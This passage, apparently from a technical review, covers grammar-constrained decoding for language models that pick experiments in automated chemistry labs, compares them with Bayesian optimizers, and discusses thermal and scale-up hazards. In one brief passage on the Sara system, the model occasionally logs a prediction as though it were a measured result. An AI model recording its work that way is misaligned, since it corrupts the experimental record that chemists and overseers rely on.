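Park and colleagues demonstrated the distortion with a deliberately awkward grammar. They asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, for a binary string that ends in 1. Without a mask, about 90% of its outputs did. The grammar allowed only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. Under the mask, only about 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model began with 0 roughly half of the time, after which it could only write 00000.

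*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of masking under the same grammar for a model that assigns equal probability to both digits at every step. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

To correct this, Park and colleagues developed an algorithm called ASAp, short for adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures. It estimates h from the outputs that it has already generated:

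1. It starts by assuming that h is 1 for every allowed token, so the first output comes from ordinary masking.
2. After each output, it goes back through the tokens and notes how much probability the mask blocked at each step. It lowers its estimates of h accordingly.
3. It uses the new estimates for the next output.

In the example of the four bases, suppose the first output is sodium carbonate. ASAp records that 90% of the probability after "sodium" was blocked, so it lowers h for "sodium" from 1 to 0.1. This reduces the chance of starting with "sodium" from 60% to 13%. Once a potassium base has also been sampled, h for "potassium" falls to 0.8, and the probabilities match the target exactly.

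With a large grammar this takes much longer. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs from Mistral 7B for each of 36 problems. ASAp came closer to the target than masking on both sets of programming problems, but not on a small set of sentence-parsing problems, and on some problems it had barely improved after 2,000 outputs. Its effect on correctness was also mixed. On one problem it gave 1,588 correct programs and masking gave 12. On another it gave 69 and masking gave 363, because masking was biased toward the most likely output. The target follows the model's own probabilities, and a distorted version of them sometimes produces more correct programs.

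ASAp's first output is no better than masking's. In a laboratory, each new result also changes the prompt and therefore all the probabilities, so ASAp would have to learn them again for every proposal.

Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, proposed a compromise that keeps most of the text after an error instead of starting again. They tested it on a simulated model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. When only four of the 27 possible strings were allowed, their method removed about 70% of the distortion. It needed 2.1 model evaluations per output token, compared with 1.7 for masking and 3.6 for ASAp.

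### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the software go back and change earlier tokens. Its example comes from programming but works just like the sodium bases. A user of the PyTorch library needs a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, `matrix_rank`, has a probability of 57% but no longer exists in the user's version. Its second choice, `linalg.matrix_rank`, has 19% and would be correct. The mask lets the model write "matrix_" and then blocks "rank", so the model most often writes `matrix_power`, an unrelated function whose probability rises from 0.20% to 57.70%.

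At this point the mask has blocked 99.59% of the probability, so AdapTrack recalculates the probability of having started with "matrix", which drops from 60.46% to 0.55%. It keeps that start with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and draws a different first token.

One test used 419 functions that had moved to a longer name in a newer version of another library, TensorFlow. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B named the right function in 7% of cases without a mask, 18% with one and 55% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the figures were 22%, 36% and 49%. The gains were smaller on general programming exercises, where the same model solved 65%, 64% and 69%. Masking therefore matters most when the model strongly favours something that isn't available, which is common in a laboratory with a short list of reagents.

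Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, does the extra work in a single preparation step. For each grammar, it draws 1,000 outputs from the unmasked model and records whether each is valid. A small statistical model then learns to predict h from the next token and the position in the grammar, which the masking engine already tracks. During decoding, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. Blocked tokens still have zero probability, so the guarantee holds.

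The table gives averages over 14 grammars for short programs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution is from the target. It is 0 when the two are identical and about 0.42 for masking in the four-base example.

| Method | Divergence from the target | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
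| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

ASAp did worse than masking partly because the researchers stopped it after 100 outputs per grammar. SHIM was less consistent on database queries, where plain masking remained closest to the target on one of four. SHIM also has to be fitted again for each grammar, which takes minutes. That is fine for a fixed list but awkward for one that changes before every proposal.

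Training can also adapt the model to the grammar. *GrammarRL* describes a training method that needs no correct answers. For each input, the model writes several outputs under the mask. A frozen copy then rates each output by how likely it is without the mask and by how well the copy could reconstruct the input from it. Training makes the better-rated outputs more likely. Across three language tasks, this improved scores by an average of 9.8 points over a masked model that always takes the most likely token. Using only one of the two ratings sometimes left the model worse than before training.

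### Scoring every entry on a short list

If the list is short, none of these approximations is necessary. The software can compute the target directly:

1. It gives the model the prompt followed by one entry and reads off the probability of each token in the entry, including the end token.
2. It multiplies these probabilities and repeats the calculation for every other entry.
3. It divides each product by the total and draws one entry at random with the resulting probabilities, or takes the one with the highest.

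The products for the four bases are 0.036, 0.024, 0.20 and 0.12, and dividing each by their total of 0.38 gives the target. The software chooses only among the entries it scored, so every result is on the list even without a mask.

The calculation takes little compute because entries that begin alike share their first steps. The list of 480 experiments has 6 solvents, 28 allowed pairs of solvent and base, and 112 allowed combinations of solvent, base and catalyst. If each value were a single token, and ignoring the end token, the model would have to run only 147 times to score all 480 experiments, once at the start and once after each of these beginnings. Real names take several tokens, so the true number is higher, but a model can process many entries at once. Scoring a space of 88,000 conditions before every proposal would take a lot of compute, and scoring the 573 million liquid mixtures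 at Liverpool would be impractical.

The scores have to come from the model without a mask, because masking rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens at every step. An entry can get a high masked probability even if the model reaches it only through tokens that had low probability before masking. *GrammarRL* scores its candidates without a mask for the same reason.

Scoring also shows the total probability of the list, which is not visible with a mask. A total of 38% means that the model would have named a listed base 38% of the time without the mask. If the total were 0.1%, the model would almost always have proposed something else, and a chemist might want to see those proposals.

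Many hosted services don't report the probability of text the user supplies, so a laboratory will usually need to run its own model for this. Each score is the probability of one spelling of a substance, not of the substance itself. Suppose a model picks potassium carbonate half the time but writes it as K2CO3 in nine out of ten of those cases. The text "potassium carbonate" then has a probability of 5%. If the list uses the full name for this base and the usual formula for another, the comparison is unfair to potassium carbonate. Showing the model the exact spellings in the prompt reduces this problem.

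### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt can change which entry the model picks, but it can't add an entry to the list. Suppose a user adds that the laboratory has run out of sodium hydride, and the probability of "potassium" as the first token rises from 40% to 85%. If the probabilities after "potassium" stay the same, potassium carbonate becomes the most frequent pick, at 0.85 × 0.625, or 53%.

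Small changes in prompt wording can have large effects. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) compared two prompts that asked for the same format without a mask, one with instructions only and one with worked examples. On a set of school-level mathematics problems, the examples raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 13% to 48% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 77% to 70% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Both models date from 2024, and larger current models are probably less sensitive to wording.

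The order of the options can also affect the pick, because language models sometimes favour an option for its position or letter when they answer multiple-choice questions. The size of this effect on a particular model's choice of reagents is hard to predict but easy to test. A laboratory can give the model the same results and the same list in twenty different orders and count the picks. If the picks depend on the order, the software can shuffle the list before each proposal so that no reagent consistently benefits from its place in the list. With exact scoring, it can average each entry's probability over several orders.

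With a closed list, a laboratory can predict which experiments are possible, but not the sequence in which a campaign will run them. To reproduce a campaign's choices, the laboratory would need to record the model version, the full prompt, the order of the list and the sampling settings.

### Do format restrictions harm reasoning?

Masking can also change which option the model prefers. A language model often reaches a better answer if it writes out its reasoning first, and a mask that applies from the first token prevents that.

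In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions made models worse at reasoning. Defenders of constrained decoding replied that the compared prompts were not equivalent, so the prompts rather than the constraint might have caused the decline.

Reddy and colleagues separated the two effects on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. They first described the required JSON format in the prompt without enforcing it, and then added a mask. They also tested a method of their own, in which the model writes a free draft and then produces the final answer under the mask with the draft in view. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

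| Model | Plain prompt, no mask | Format in prompt, no mask | Format in prompt, mask | Free draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the format lowered scores by at most about 5 points. Applying the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28, so for these models the constraint itself causes most of the loss. The paper attributes this to the low probability of the tokens that the format requires. A model that would normally begin with "The answer is" has to begin with a brace, and each forced token moves the output further from what the model would otherwise have written.

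Another likely cause is that the mask leaves no room for free text before the JSON. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and may write only the final answer. Under the mask it answers 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1. When it writes a draft first, it gives the correct answer, 14. The mask allows the same tokens for the answer in both cases, but the draft raises the probability of the right ones.

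The draft recovered much of the loss, but the 14B model's accuracy was still 17 points lower than with a plain prompt and no mask.

Masking also clearly helped when the format was unfamiliar. In a test that required formal logic notation, models given only instructions or examples almost never produced an answer that was both valid and correct. With a mask, they did so in 15% to 23% of cases, and in 18% to 32% when they wrote a draft first.

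### When constraints help programmers

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) found that masking can help or harm the same model, depending on what the constraint excludes. They call a constraint complete if it allows every valid program.

Their first test used a constraint for the programming language TypeScript that blocks many errors but also some valid code. For example, it doesn't let a program call a function defined further down. All six models solved fewer exercises with the constraint than without it in nearly every setting. Qwen2.5 32B's solve rate fell from 82% to 72%.

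In one exercise, the model needed a helper function called `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined later. The mask allowed "is" but blocked the rest of the name, so the model wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that checks whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong results. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

The second test used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, with a grammar that allows every valid file. The researchers then removed one small freedom, the optional space before an equals sign. The table shows how often the output matched the reference exactly:

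| Model | No mask | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a lot but didn't help the largest, which rarely made syntax errors. Forbidding a single space made the largest model fail almost completely, mostly because it ran out of time, while forbidding comments made no difference. A restriction that looks trivial to a person can still force the model to depart from what it would usually write at every line.

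A vetted list resembles the incomplete TypeScript constraint because it leaves out many reagents that would work and that the model could readily propose. Biagiola and colleagues reduced the harm by training the models on the constraint, which raised Qwen2.5 32B from 72% to 78% with the mask. Showing the reagent list in the prompt is a much simpler way to do something similar. The TOML result also suggests writing the entries with the names, spacing and punctuation usual in chemistry, and testing the format before a campaign.

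### Free reasoning before a constrained choice

A laboratory can let the model reason without restrictions and constrain only the field that names the experiment. CRANE, a method that Banerjee and colleagues published in 2025, switches between free reasoning and constrained text within one output. Reddy and colleagues point out that this no longer helps if the format has to begin with the first token, as in a tool call. They therefore use two separate steps. In a campaign the procedure could look like this:

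1. The software puts the earlier results and the current list into the prompt.
2. The model discusses the options in free text and ends by naming its choice. The software stores this text but never passes it to an instrument.
3. In a second request, the model sees its own reasoning and writes the final choice under the mask. If the list is short and the model's probabilities are available, the software can score every entry instead.
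4. The execution check looks up the choice in the approved table.

The guarantee applies only to the third step, which is enough because only that step's output can reach the robot. The reasoning may mention any substance. With two requests, the constraint also doesn't depend on the model writing a particular marker to end its reasoning.

A smaller model can handle the second step. Reddy and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write the drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn them into constrained answers. This pair got about 91% of the school-level problems right, compared with 86% for a single masked 14-billion-parameter model. If there is time for several attempts, it is better to generate several drafts than several masked answers. With 13 drafts and a majority vote, average accuracy on these problems was 83%, compared with 73% for a vote among 13 masked answers.

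The model should be shown the list before it reasons freely. Suppose it hasn't seen the list and concludes that sodium hydride, which isn't on it, is the best base. In the final step it will write "sodium" with near certainty, and the mask will then force it to complete the name as sodium carbonate or sodium acetate. This is the most extreme form of the distortion described at the beginning, and the stored reasoning would support a different base from the one the robot uses. Exact scoring would avoid the forced "sodium", but it would have to rank the listed bases by the tiny probabilities left over.

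The software can compare the base named at the end of the model's reasoning with the one chosen under the mask. If they differ, it can tell the model which option was unavailable and ask it to reason again. This takes seconds and may avoid wasting hours on an experiment.

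## How list-bound language models compare with classical optimizers

A Bayesian optimizer stays inside its search space without a mask and costs almost nothing to run. A laboratory that already has a vetted list therefore gains from a language model only if the model finds better experiments on that list. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues tested this in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025), using six reaction datasets in which chemists had already measured every combination of a fixed set of options.

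### Six fully measured reaction datasets

Because every result was already in a table, the software could look up the outcome of each proposal instead of running a reaction. Each campaign had a budget of 20 experiments, chosen one at a time. The proposers were:

- **Language models.** Twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran in 18 configurations, since some ran with different amounts of reasoning.
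- **Bayesian optimization.** Six variants from the Atlas package combined three acquisition functions with two ways of describing a chemical, either as a bare label or through calculated molecular properties called descriptors. Each campaign began with one random experiment, followed by 20 that the optimizer chose.
- **Random sampling.** This drew experiments from the table without repeating any.

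Every proposer ran 20 campaigns on each dataset, for a total of 3,000 campaigns.

### Off-list and repeated suggestions

MacKnight and colleagues listed all valid options in the system prompt. They also used function calling to make the model pick each value from the list, but report that this "does not always hold", which is normal for tool calls without strict mode. An off-list suggestion returned no result but still used up one of the 20 experiments allowed. The paper charts off-list suggestions by model and dataset but doesn't give an overall rate.

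A correctly built mask would have prevented this loss. The paper describes each dataset as containing every combination of its options. The largest, for example, has 3 bases, 4 ligands, 16 aryl halides and 24 additives, which gives 3 × 4 × 16 × 24 = 4,608 entries. Even a separate enum for each field would therefore allow exactly the combinations on the list.

The penalty is also harsher than in a laboratory, where an execution check would stop an off-list proposal before it used up an experiment. The benchmark may therefore understate how well the same models could perform if restricted to the list.

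The prompt also listed every earlier experiment with its result and included an instruction never to repeat one. Several models followed this instruction well, but others struggled. Models that often repeated experiments tended to settle early on mediocre conditions and finish with poor results. In most of these campaigns, a repeat gave no new information because the table returned the same number. The optimizer avoided repeats because it scored only untested combinations, and MacKnight and colleagues recommend adding a similar check for language models.

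### How widely each proposer searched

To measure exploration, the researchers counted how often a campaign chose each option. If a field has n options and Pⱼ is the share of experiments that used option j, the field's normalized entropy is

H = −Σⱼ Pⱼ · log₂ Pⱼ / log₂ n

A campaign's score is the average of its scores for each field. With four bases to choose from, a campaign that always uses the same base scores 0 for the base field. Splitting the experiments evenly between two bases gives 0.5, and using all four equally gives 1.

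Language models generally tried a wider range of options than Bayesian optimization did. MacKnight and colleagues suggest that chemical knowledge from training lets the models search widely without wasting many experiments. Searching widely is not an advantage by itself, since random sampling does it too.

The measure is calculated separately for each field, so it doesn't show how many combinations a campaign has tested. Suppose there are four bases and four solvents, and a campaign pairs each base with a different solvent and never changes the pairs. If it runs each pair five times, it scores 1 for both fields, although it has tested only 4 of the 16 combinations.

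### Where the models won and lost

For each configuration, the researchers took the best result from each of 20 campaigns and calculated the median. The table gives the range of these medians. The first five rows show percent yield or conversion, and the last shows a score that rewards the desired product and penalizes an unwanted one.

| Reaction | Conditions | Random sampling | Language models | Bayesian optimization |
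|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki coupling (conversion) | 960 | 100 | 87.2–100 | 100 |
| Suzuki coupling (yield) | 3,696 | 94.2 | 92.8–97.0 | 90.1–96.2 |
| Reductive amination | 768 | 99.0 | 97.0–100 | 72.5–100 |
| Amide coupling | 648 | 91.0 | 92.7–98.8 | 88.5–92.8 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig amination | 4,608 | 84.0 | 81.0–98.9 | 75.0–89.4 |
| Chan–Lam coupling | 1,920 | 58.4 | 40.6–69.0 | 64.1–74.9 |

The language models were most clearly ahead in the amide coupling and the Buchwald–Hartwig amination, which joins carbon to nitrogen with a palladium catalyst. In the amide coupling, 16 of the 18 language-model configurations reached a median of 98.8%, while no Bayesian variant got past 92.8%.

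Random sampling did surprisingly well. If 5% of the conditions on a list are good, 20 random experiments have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one of them. Across all datasets, the Bayesian variants did significantly better than random sampling in 6 of 36 comparisons and significantly worse in 9. The language models did significantly better in 39 of 108 and significantly worse in 8. With so many comparisons, a few of these differences are probably due to chance.

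An optimizer that does worse than random sampling is a weak baseline, so the results don't show that language models would beat a well-configured one. In the reductive amination, the three variants that used bare labels reached medians of only 72.5% to 76%, while those with descriptors reached 99.5% to 100%. But descriptors made the optimizer worse on the Buchwald–Hartwig data, so users can't just add them for every reaction. Starting from a single random experiment also gives the surrogate model little data.

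Bayesian optimization performed best on the Chan–Lam coupling, the only task with two goals. Most conditions had several measurements, which sometimes disagreed, and the benchmark scored each condition by its worst one. MacKnight and colleagues suspect that the language models gave too much weight to single high values. Scoring by the average or the best measurement improved the models' results. Several models also did better when the prompt included the paper that reported the reaction, but that paper is about finding the best conditions, so including it gave them a large hint.

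### How far the result carries over to a laboratory

Some of the datasets let the proposer choose the starting materials. The amide dataset, for example, has three acids and three amines, which make nine products. A proposer can raise the yield by making a different amide, but this doesn't help a chemist who needs a particular one. *ChemBOMAS* (Han, Ai and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem in the Buchwald–Hartwig data by testing on two subsets with consistent reactants and products.

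The published results might also have been in the models' training data. MacKnight and colleagues think this is an unlikely explanation, because the models did well on the amide data, which had appeared only recently. Han and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict yields directly, and its predictions were worse than guessing the average yield every time, which would give an R² of 0. Its R² was −0.55 for the Suzuki yields and −1.04 for the Buchwald–Hartwig yields. Han and colleagues conclude that the datasets were not in its training data, though a model can be trained on a table without being able to reproduce it.

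In MacKnight and colleagues' test, GPT-5 still tied for the highest median on the Suzuki yields. A model can evidently make good choices without predicting yields accurately, perhaps because it only needs to identify which options are worth trying. But on the Buchwald–Hartwig data, GPT-5 did no better than random sampling.

Newer models have superseded all twelve, so the ranking of individual models is out of date. The newer models probably repeat themselves less and follow the list more reliably, but they don't remove the problems with the optimizer's settings or the choice of starting materials.

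MacKnight and colleagues recommend language models for difficult choices among named options in well-studied chemistry. They recommend Bayesian optimization for continuous variables, unfamiliar reactions and possibly problems with multiple goals. The price of using a language model matters little, because it came to about $0.16 to $2.14 per 20-experiment campaign for the three models whose prices they list, and the experiments themselves usually cost far more.

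### Combining a language model with an optimizer

A laboratory doesn't have to choose between the two. Several systems use the language model's chemical knowledge and leave most of the numerical work to conventional software. They differ in how much control the model has:

| System | What the language model supplies | What makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| MacKnight and colleagues' models | A complete experiment | The language model |
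| GOLLuM | A numerical description of each listed experiment | An acquisition function |
| ChemBOMAS | Groups of similar options and predicted yields | An acquisition function |
| CARE | A program that scores the remaining experiments | A fixed rule that compares two candidates |
| Sara | A search strategy and a complete experiment | The language model |

In GOLLuM, ChemBOMAS and CARE, conventional code picks experiments from an existing list. Nothing the language model writes can add an unlisted one, so these systems don't need a mask.

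#### GOLLuM

In *GOLLuM* (Ranković and Schwaller, 2025), software describes each listed experiment in text, and a language model converts the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. A Gaussian process predicts yields from these vectors, and an acquisition function picks the next experiment, so the language model never writes a proposal.

The software also trains the language model on the results. It adjusts a small set of added weights together with the settings of the Gaussian process, which moves experiments with similar yields closer together and those with different yields further apart. In the Buchwald–Hartwig data, for example, high-yielding reactions with aryl iodides separated from lower-yielding ones with aryl chlorides. The Gaussian process can then use the result of one experiment to better predict the yields of its neighbours.

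Ranković and Schwaller tested this on five Buchwald–Hartwig reactions with about 790 conditions each. Every campaign began with ten results from the lower half of the yields. After 50 more experiments, the method had found on average 43% of the top 5% of conditions (about 17 of 40), compared with 24% (about 10) when the language model's weights stayed fixed. The language model was T5, a general-purpose model that predates the current generation of chatbots. Across 19 chemistry benchmarks, the method came first in half and second in the others.

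Han and colleagues' ChemBOMAS uses one language model to group the listed options by chemical properties and another, trained on 1% of the measured results, to predict the yields of all the other conditions. Bayesian optimization then searches the most promising groups, using the predictions as provisional data. ChemBOMAS reached good conditions two to five times as fast as the comparison methods.

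#### CARE

CARE, which Liu and colleagues developed for reaction optimization, keeps a conventional choice in reserve at every step:

1. Several numerical methods rank the untested conditions. The top condition in their combined ranking becomes the default.
2. GPT-5.4 keeps, revises or replaces a program that scores the same conditions. The software checks that the program runs, gives every condition a finite score, and gives the same scores if the list is in a different order.
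3. The condition with the highest score becomes the alternative. Fixed rules may replace it with another listed condition, either to search a promising area more closely or to cover a neglected one.
4. A final rule compares the two candidates and takes the alternative only if it scores high enough against the default. If the program fails its checks, the default wins automatically.

Liu and colleagues replayed 30 campaigns on each of eight tasks, with five starting results and ten further choices. They measured regret, the gap between the best result found and the best on the list, as a percentage of the full range of results. These are the averages for four tasks:

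| Task | CARE | Numerical methods alone | Model's program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki coupling | 0.8 | 10.3 | about 23 |
| Amide coupling | 7.9 | 16.1 | 18.8 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig, first of five tasks | 1.2 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| Direct arylation | 8.3 | 20.6 | 14.8 |

The program alone did better than the numerical methods on two of these tasks and worse on the other two. The combination did best on all four, even though it rarely departed from the default. On the Suzuki task, the final rule chose the alternative in 52 of 300 decisions, and 21 of those 52 gave a new best result. On the amide task, it chose the alternative in 36 of 300 decisions, and 9 of those 36 gave a new best result.

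CARE also had lower regret than five other optimization methods on all eight tasks. Most of these methods were the researchers' own adaptations, and each used one fixed configuration, so a specialist might get better results from them. The Suzuki yields came from a statistical model of the reaction, and the other tasks used stored measurements. Liu and colleagues point out that their checks on the program don't establish that its chemistry is sound.

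#### Sara

In Sara, the system described in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, a language model operates a Bayesian optimization package called lenz through typed commands and makes the final choice of experiment. The model, either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT 5.5, can request suggestions, look up predictions, check how well the surrogate fits the data, narrow the search region or change the acquisition function. The experiment it chooses may be the package's suggestion, a modified version of it, or the model's own idea.

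The researchers tested Sara on formulas that imitate four named reactions, each with six continuous variables. The table shows the median gap over ten runs between the best yield found and the best possible yield. Ax is an established Bayesian optimization package. LLAMBO uses no surrogate model and instead prompts a language model, here Claude Opus 4.8, for the next experiment.

| Reaction | Ax | LLAMBO | Sara with Claude Opus 4.8 | Sara with GPT 5.5 |
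|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki | 1.3 | 38.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Heck | 2.3 | 24.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig | 7.4 | 38.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Grignard | 7.0 | 36.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

LLAMBO started well but then stalled far from the best yield, whereas in MacKnight and colleagues' results, models without a surrogate often beat the optimizer. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Chemistry texts can help a model choose between named ligands, but they rarely give the best combination of six numbers. A surrogate can find that combination by fitting the measurements.

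Sara also had an advantage because the formulas imitate real reactions, so general chemical knowledge helps locate the right region. On standard mathematical test functions with disguised names and shifted solutions, Sara performed about as well as Ax.

Sara can override the optimizer's suggestion and change its bounds, so a laboratory with a vetted list needs an execution check on every experiment Sara commits. In early tests, the model occasionally recorded a prediction as if it were a measurement. The developers added a rule against this to the prompt and found it effective. A laboratory would be safer letting only the instrument's software write results to the record.

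### What an optimizer offers besides a search space

A grammar gives a language model a fixed search space, but conventional optimizers usually have other useful properties as well:

| Property | Does a grammar supply it? | Can other code supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| No repeated experiments | Only if the software rebuilds the grammar after each proposal | Yes, by checking the record |
| An explicit uncertainty estimate | No | Yes, with a separate statistical model |
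| A stated selection rule | No | Yes, if code makes the final choice |
| Reproducibility from a seed | No | Sometimes with a local model; not for a hosted model's choices |

None of these properties guarantees good choices. Random sampling without replacement has all of them except the uncertainty estimate, yet it doesn't use earlier results to choose later experiments.

#### No repeats

A fixed grammar allows the model to propose an experiment that has already been run. To prevent this, the laboratory can either rebuild the grammar without the completed experiments or have the execution check reject repeats. The check is easier to add, but a model that strongly favours one experiment may propose it several times in a row.

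#### An uncertainty estimate

A language model's token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write a piece of text. They don't measure uncertainty about a yield, as a Gaussian process's estimates do, although the two may look alike. If the mask leaves only one option, that option's probability is 100%, even if nobody knows how well it works.

Other software can supply an uncertainty estimate by fitting a Gaussian process to the same results and showing its predictions to the language model, as Sara does. The estimate describes the Gaussian process's uncertainty and may have little to do with why the language model chose an experiment. It can also be misleading if the Gaussian process suits the problem badly. Ranković and Schwaller compared 14 ways of representing experiments and found that the choice strongly affected how many good conditions the optimizer discovered.

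#### A selection rule

If an optimizer picks the condition with the highest expected improvement, anyone with the data and the fitted surrogate can recalculate the scores and confirm the choice. A grammar doesn't allow the same check, because it restricts a language model to the listed options without specifying how to choose among them.

MacKnight and colleagues' models explained every suggestion, which may help a chemist spot a mistake. But an explanation of one experiment contains no scores for the others, so nobody can use it to verify that the model picked the best one. CARE's programs do score the alternatives, and Liu and colleagues store the program, both candidates and the decision before they reveal the result.

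When the list is short, always choosing the entry the language model scores highest is also a definite rule, and another laboratory with the same model and prompt can check the calculation. But the rule doesn't explain why the model gives that entry a high probability.

#### Reproducibility

Given the same data, software version and random seed, a classical optimizer should make the same choices again, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Users have to record the seed to repeat a run. MacKnight and colleagues did not fix the seed, so that their Bayesian campaigns would be independent.

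A grammar still lets a language model pick any allowed entry. If the laboratory runs the model itself and fixes every setting, including the seed, it will usually get the same output again. The provider of a hosted model controls the software and may change or retire the model. MacKnight and colleagues, for example, requested one model as "claude-3-7-sonnet-latest", which leaves the exact version to the provider.

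Stored outputs can partly make up for this. Liu and colleagues sampled their scoring programs from the language model at a temperature of 1.0, so a new request may produce a different program. Because they kept the original programs and prompts, others can rerun a program, get the same scores, and verify how CARE reached a past decision.

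## Hazards that remain when every proposal is on the list

A laboratory can have an accident even if the mask and the execution check both work, because they only compare a proposal with approved text. The entry "THF K2CO3 B 40" from the example list specifies a solvent, a base, a catalyst and a temperature. The robot also needs the amount of each substance, how fast to add it and which bottle to take it from. An entry that doesn't specify these details covers many different experiments, some of which may be outside the safe set.

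### Concentration

The list of 480 experiments has no field for concentration. Suppose a reaction releases 100 kJ of heat per mole, and a litre of the mixture absorbs 1.8 kJ for each degree it warms, a plausible value for an organic solvent. If no heat escapes, the temperature rises by

ΔT = (heat per mole × concentration) / heat capacity per litre

Chemists call this the adiabatic temperature rise. For a reaction that starts at 40 °C, the formula gives:

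| Concentration (mol/L) | Temperature rise | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 K | 46 °C |
| 0.5 | 28 K | 68 °C |
| 1 | 56 K | 96 °C |
| 3 | 167 K | 207 °C |

All four rows match the same entry on the list. THF boils at 66 °C, so only the most dilute mixture is sure to stay below the boiling point if the cooling fails. The others could boil over in an open flask or build up pressure in a sealed vial.

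The same formula gives the highest concentration that keeps THF from boiling without cooling. This limit is 0.74 mol/L for a reaction that starts at 25 °C, 0.47 mol/L at 40 °C and 0.11 mol/L at 60 °C. If the chemist adds a concentration field, its limit should therefore depend on the temperature. A branching grammar can express this the same way it links temperature to solvent.

The heat can also set off a second reaction. DMSO absorbs about 2.1 kJ per litre per degree, so the reaction above, run at 3 mol/L in a sealed vessel from the list's maximum of 100 °C, could reach about 243 °C. That is 14 degrees below the 257 °C at which Yang's mixture of DMSO and potassium carbonate began to decompose.

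### Volume

The adiabatic temperature rise is the same in a vial and in an industrial reactor, but the mixture comes closer to it in the reactor, because the reaction produces heat throughout the liquid and the liquid loses heat only through its surface. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has 100 times the wall area.

Suppose the 1 mol/L reaction releases its heat evenly over an hour. The vessel is a cylinder as tall as it is wide, and each square metre of its side wall carries away 100 W for every degree between the mixture and the coolant. To lose heat as fast as the reaction produces it, the mixture has to be this much warmer than the coolant:

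| Volume | Temperature difference needed |
|---|---|
| 5 mL | 1.3 K |
| 5 L | 13 K |
| 5,000 L | 129 K |

The last figure is more than twice the reaction's adiabatic temperature rise of 56 K, so at 5,000 litres most of the heat stays in the mixture.

Even at 5 litres, the calculation underestimates the temperature rise. Many reactions run about twice as fast when they are 10 degrees warmer, so a mixture 13 degrees above the coolant produces heat more than twice as fast as planned. Cooling increases only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant. If the reaction keeps producing heat faster than the coolant removes it, the result is a thermal runaway.

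An approval based on 5 mL vials doesn't cover a 5 L flask. This matters most after a successful campaign, when someone takes the best entry on the list and makes a larger amount. Recording the maximum volume with each approval and enforcing it in the execution check would prevent an unreviewed change of scale.

### Rate and order of addition

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for self-driving laboratories, includes an example in which only the speed of addition is wrong. An AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicts that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command and requests a slower addition. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts. A list that names only the catalyst and its amount would allow both versions.

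Slow addition works best with a reactant that the reaction uses up as it arrives, because stopping the pump then soon stops the heat. It works less well with a catalyst, which the reaction doesn't use up. If the cooling fails after ten minutes, the catalyst already in the vessel keeps the reaction going even with the pump off.

Low temperatures can be hazardous too. If the mixture is too cold to react, the added reactant accumulates, and the reaction may release much of its heat at once when it starts. A chemist who approves a range of 25 to 60 °C after checking only the hot end could miss this hazard.

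The order of addition can matter as much as the speed. Chemists dilute sulfuric acid by pouring it into water, because water poured into the concentrated acid can boil and spatter. A grammar that requires alphabetical order to avoid duplicate mixtures would put "sulfuric acid" before "water". If the robot adds ingredients in the order the proposal names them, it would add water to the concentrated acid every time. The software should therefore take the order of addition from a separate, reviewed field.

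### Bottles that don't match their names

A grammar checks the name of a substance but can't check what is in the bottle the robot dispenses from. Suppliers sell sodium hydride both as a dry powder and as a 60% dispersion in mineral oil. If the chemist approved an amount for the dispersion and someone loads the dry powder, the reaction gets 67% more active base. THF can form explosive peroxides when stored in contact with air, so an old bottle may be dangerous even if its label is correct.

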